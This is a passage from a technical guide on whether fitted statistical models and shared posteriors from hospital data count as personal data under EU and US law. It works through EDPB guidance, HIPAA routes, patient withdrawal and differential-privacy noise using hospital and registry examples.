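The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) applies this test to trained models. Information about individuals can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so the EDPB wants authorities to judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its parameters, or obtaining it from its answers, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Passing a test against known attacks is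 evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

The opinion mainly discusses neural networks, but it defines a model broadly enough that a regression arguably qualifies. Whether it does hardly matters, because the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply to all kinds of data. The guidelines are still a draft, and the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026).

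According to the draft, aggregate data may relate to a person if some technique can recover information about that person from the data. In one example, a company publishes a total salary of €550,000 for its six engineers, and an internal report gives a total of €480,000 for a team of five of them. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Two posteriors fitted to data sets that differ by one patient allow the same subtraction.

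The EDPB also distinguishes leaks about individuals from knowledge about people in general. One of its tests is to produce the release with and without a person's record. If an inference about that person works only when the record is included, the release relates to that person. A hospital can run this test by refitting its model without the record. One identifiable outlier makes the whole release personal data, unless the hospital handles that part separately.

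The hospital needs a legal basis to fit the model, even if the result is anonymous, because fitting uses personal data. For health data, one of the exemptions in Article 9 of the GDPR must also apply.

### Whose knowledge counts

The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 on a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of them to the auditor Deloitte in coded form. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people, while remaining personal data for the sender. But the sender's duty to inform people of who will receive their data depends on what the sender knows when it collects the data.

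A hospital should therefore tell patients from the start that it may send results based on their records to other institutions. It shouldn't rely on the recipients being unable to identify anyone.

Whether data counts as personal also depends on the recipient's role. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB judges data sent to an independent research institute by whether the institute could identify patients. If the institute only works on the hospital's behalf, the test is whether the hospital could identify them. A coordinator that adds up summaries on the hospitals' instructions may therefore be handling personal data even if it cannot identify patients itself. In a chain of hospitals, the next one may have treated some of the same patients, so the sender has to consider what that hospital already knows.

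The EDPB accepts a contractual ban on re-identification only as a supplement to technical measures. It generally assumes that people obey the law, but it does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition.

Hospitals should plan on the current definition of personal data, although the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because somebody could use them to identify a person. The EDPB and the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data.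 Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that the member drafting that position also opposes a change.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation has been in force since March 2025, but most of its rules on research use apply only from March 2029. Researchers will work with health records in secure environments, and a public body will check each download so that only non-personal data leave. A posterior would have to pass this check. The regulation does not define anonymity separately for parameters, so the body will have to apply the GDPR test.

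The regulation also prohibits users from trying to re-identify patients. Because this ban is set by law, it carries more weight in the EDPB's analysis than a contract clause would. It does not stop a thief or prevent someone from identifying a patient by accident.

### Two routes in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most US hospitals. Its privacy rule offers two ways to show that health information no longer identifies anyone.

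The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. The list suits records much better than parameters. Five regression coefficients seem to pass because they contain no names or dates, but successive releases can still reveal listed identifiers. If a hospital publishes a new posterior every month and adds one 93-year-old in May, comparing two posteriors can reveal the patient's age and month of admission, both of which are on the list.

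Under government guidance from 2012, knowing about re-identification methods doesn't by itself amount to actual knowledge. But a hospital that has recovered a patient's record in its own test would find it much harder to claim it lacked actual knowledge.

The second route is Expert Determination. A qualified expert must conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is very small, and must document the methods and results. The expert must also consider other reasonably available information, which would include earlier posteriors. This route suits fitted parameters much better than the first, although the rule gives no number for "very small".

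### Anonymous by nature, or only after testing

Some people regard aggregate parameters as anonymous by nature, because a coefficient describes a relationship in a group and a regression usually has far fewer numbers than the records behind it. Avraam and colleagues make the technical version of this argument when they call low-dimensional summaries "not directly disclosive". Recital 162 of the GDPR supports it legally by describing the result of statistical processing as aggregate data, not personal data. But the recital also assumes that nobody uses the result for decisions about a particular person, and doctors use prediction models to make such decisions.

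Others think that a hospital must demonstrate anonymity. Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues (2021) warn in *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that statistics on small groups, such as patients with rare diseases, may identify people. They add that exchanging parameters over many rounds makes inference easier, because an observer can watch the model change.

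The second view is stronger. The cardiology clinic with three patients sent only totals, but those totals were enough to work out all three records. The first view also doesn't account for earlier releases, which can turn a harmless total into one person's data. Supporters of the first view are right that fully investigating every average would be wasteful, and the EDPB agrees that identifying people from aggregates is often harder, depending on how many people they cover. For a large group and a single release, the test can be short.

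Scheibner and colleagues argue that encrypted data can meet the legal standard for anonymity during the calculation. In their system, the parties compute on encrypted numbers and each site holds only a fragment of the key, so no site can decrypt anything alone. The EDPB is more cautious because encryption is designed to be reversible, and it asks whether anyone with access could realistically decrypt the data. Either way, the parties eventually decrypt the combined result, which needs to be tested separately.

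### When a patient or a site withdraws

If a hospital leaves a parallel network, the coordinator can subtract its contribution from the combined posterior. In the earlier example with ten equal sites, the combined posterior had a precision of 14 and a mean of 10/14 = 0.71. Each site had reported a precision of 5 and a mean of 0.2, using a prior of precision 4. Removing one site takes 5 − 4 = 1 from the precision and 5 × 0.2 = 1 from the weighted sum. The new mean is 9/13 = 0.69, the same as the other nine sites would have produced alone.

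This works only if the coordinator kept the departing hospital's summary. With a secure sum, the coordinator never saw that summary, so the remaining hospitals have to repeat the sum. Subtracting the new total from the old one then reveals the departing hospital's summary.

When a hospital in a chain withdraws its data, later hospitals have already built on it. If the fifth of 12 hospitals leaves, the seven after it have to refit their models, starting from the fourth posterior. If the network kept every stage as a normal distribution, it can instead subtract the fourth stage from the fifth to get the departing hospital's contribution, then subtract that from the final posterior. This is exact for normal posteriors and approximate otherwise. Stored stages also expose every hospital's contribution to anyone who obtains them, so they need the same protection as records.

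If an institution releases a corrected model as soon as a single patient withdraws, comparing it with the previous release would isolate that patient's record. Leaving the patient out of the next scheduled release is safer, because many other records change then too.

The law does not always require institutions to correct a fitted model after a patient withdraws. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and the right to erasure has an exception where deletion would seriously impair research. If the released model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it. HIPAA lets patients revoke an authorization, but not for uses the hospital has already made in reliance on it.

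Recipients still have any copies of the posterior already sent to them, and a partner may have used it as a prior and published the result. Sites should agree before sharing which copies recipients must delete and which analyses they must rerun, and patients should know before they consent that some uses can't be undone.

### Seven steps to a decision

A hospital can work through the following steps in order. The first four take little effort and often settle the matter.

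1. It writes down the purpose, everyone who will see the numbers and anyone who might receive them later. If the coordinator needs only a total, no one else should see the site's own summary.
2. It divides the number of patients by the number of parameters. The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to parameters among the things a model's documentation should cover, but no law sets a minimum.
3. It tabulates the yes-or-no variables and categories against each other and against the outcome. Small groups are a warning sign, and so are groups in which everyone has the same outcome. If all 30 patients with a certain characteristic tested positive, the table reveals every one of their results.
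4. It lists earlier releases about the same patients, including those from other studies, and checks what a recipient could learn by subtraction.
5. It measures leakage by refitting without each patient in turn, or without the most unusual ones if there are too many patients, and by attacking the release with the information that recipients really have.
6. If the risk is still too high, it adds noise within a fixed privacy budget and checks that the result is still useful. If it isn't, the hospital restricts access or does not release the summary.
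7. It records the data snapshot, the tests, the decision and a date for reviewing it. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment because re-identification gets easier over time.

### A hospital with 49 patients

The smallest hospital in the trauma example has 49 patients. Suppose it wants to send a coordinator its estimates and precision matrix for a logistic regression of death on age, sex, injury severity and coma score. The model has five parameters, so the message contains 20 numbers. The coordinator will combine them with summaries from two other hospitals, which have 106 and 216 patients. Those hospitals deserve more attention than the coordinator, because hospitals often transfer trauma patients to each other.

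The hospital has almost ten patients per parameter, well above DataSHIELD's minimum of about three, but each patient still has considerable influence on the estimates. In a linear regression of this size, removing a typical patient whose outcome is one noise standard deviation from the prediction moves the estimates by about 0.36 posterior standard deviations overall. With 120,000 patients, the shift would be 0.006.

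Suppose that nine of the patients are women and two of them died. If sex were the only predictor and the prior were flat, the receiver could recover both counts. The coefficients would give a death rate of 22% for women, and the precision matrix would give n × 0.22 × 0.78 = 1.56, where n is the number of women, so n is 9. DataSHIELD's default rules would block a table with a cell that small but allow this regression. The other three predictors make exact recovery harder, but the hospital should still treat the small cell as a risk.

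This is the first release about these patients, so a partner has no earlier release to subtract from it. The hospital should freeze its data and decide now whether to allow BFI's extra round, which would be a second release about the same people. It can then refit the model 49 times, leaving out one patient each time, and check what a partner could learn about the patients it transferred.

Adding noise at this site would make the summary useless. At the overall death rate of 30%, the hospital has about 15 deaths, fewer than the 19 needed for even a single count at ε = 2.

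The hospital should take part through a secure sum, so that nobody else sees its 20 numbers. The largest partner could then recover only the total for the other two hospitals, which covers 155 patients. The hospital should treat its summary as personal data under EU law and seek an Expert Determination in the US. The network can publish the combined coefficients in rounded form after testing them separately.

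### A registry with monthly updates

Suppose a registry has 120,000 patients and adds 1,000 a month. It publishes a linear regression of a health score, scaled from 0 to 1, on four yes-or-no characteristics. With 24,000 patients per parameter, each release looks safe on its own. But anyone can read a published model, so the registry has to assume some readers will compare every version.

One of the four characteristics is a disease subtype that affects one patient in 1,000. On average, one new patient a month has it, and in about 37% of months exactly one does. If the registry publishes exact sufficient statistics in such a month, subtracting the previous month's statistics reveals that patient's characteristics and score, which a test of only the latest release would miss.

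The registry could release statistics for each batch of new patients separately, adding noise with ε = 0.5, so that each record affects only one release. With this many patients, δ should be smaller than before, say one in ten million. The noise in each of the 21 numbers then has a standard deviation of about 40. The table shows how the noise affects the running total after a year for a characteristic that half the patients share. This total includes one noisy release for the original 120,000 patients.

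| Updates | Noise in the total | Increase in total error | Releases per year with exactly one new patient with the subtype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | 145 | 28% | 4.4 |
| Quarterly | 90 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Yearly | 57 | 5% | Almost none |

The noise that protects patients with the rare subtype also ruins the estimate for them. After a year, the registry has only about 132 such patients, compared with noise of 57 to 145. The registry should merge the subtype with a more common one before publishing.

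Quarterly updates are a reasonable compromise unless doctors need monthly figures. Withdrawals and corrections should affect only future releases, because reissuing an old quarter without one patient would be a second release about everyone else in that quarter, doubling their ε to 1.
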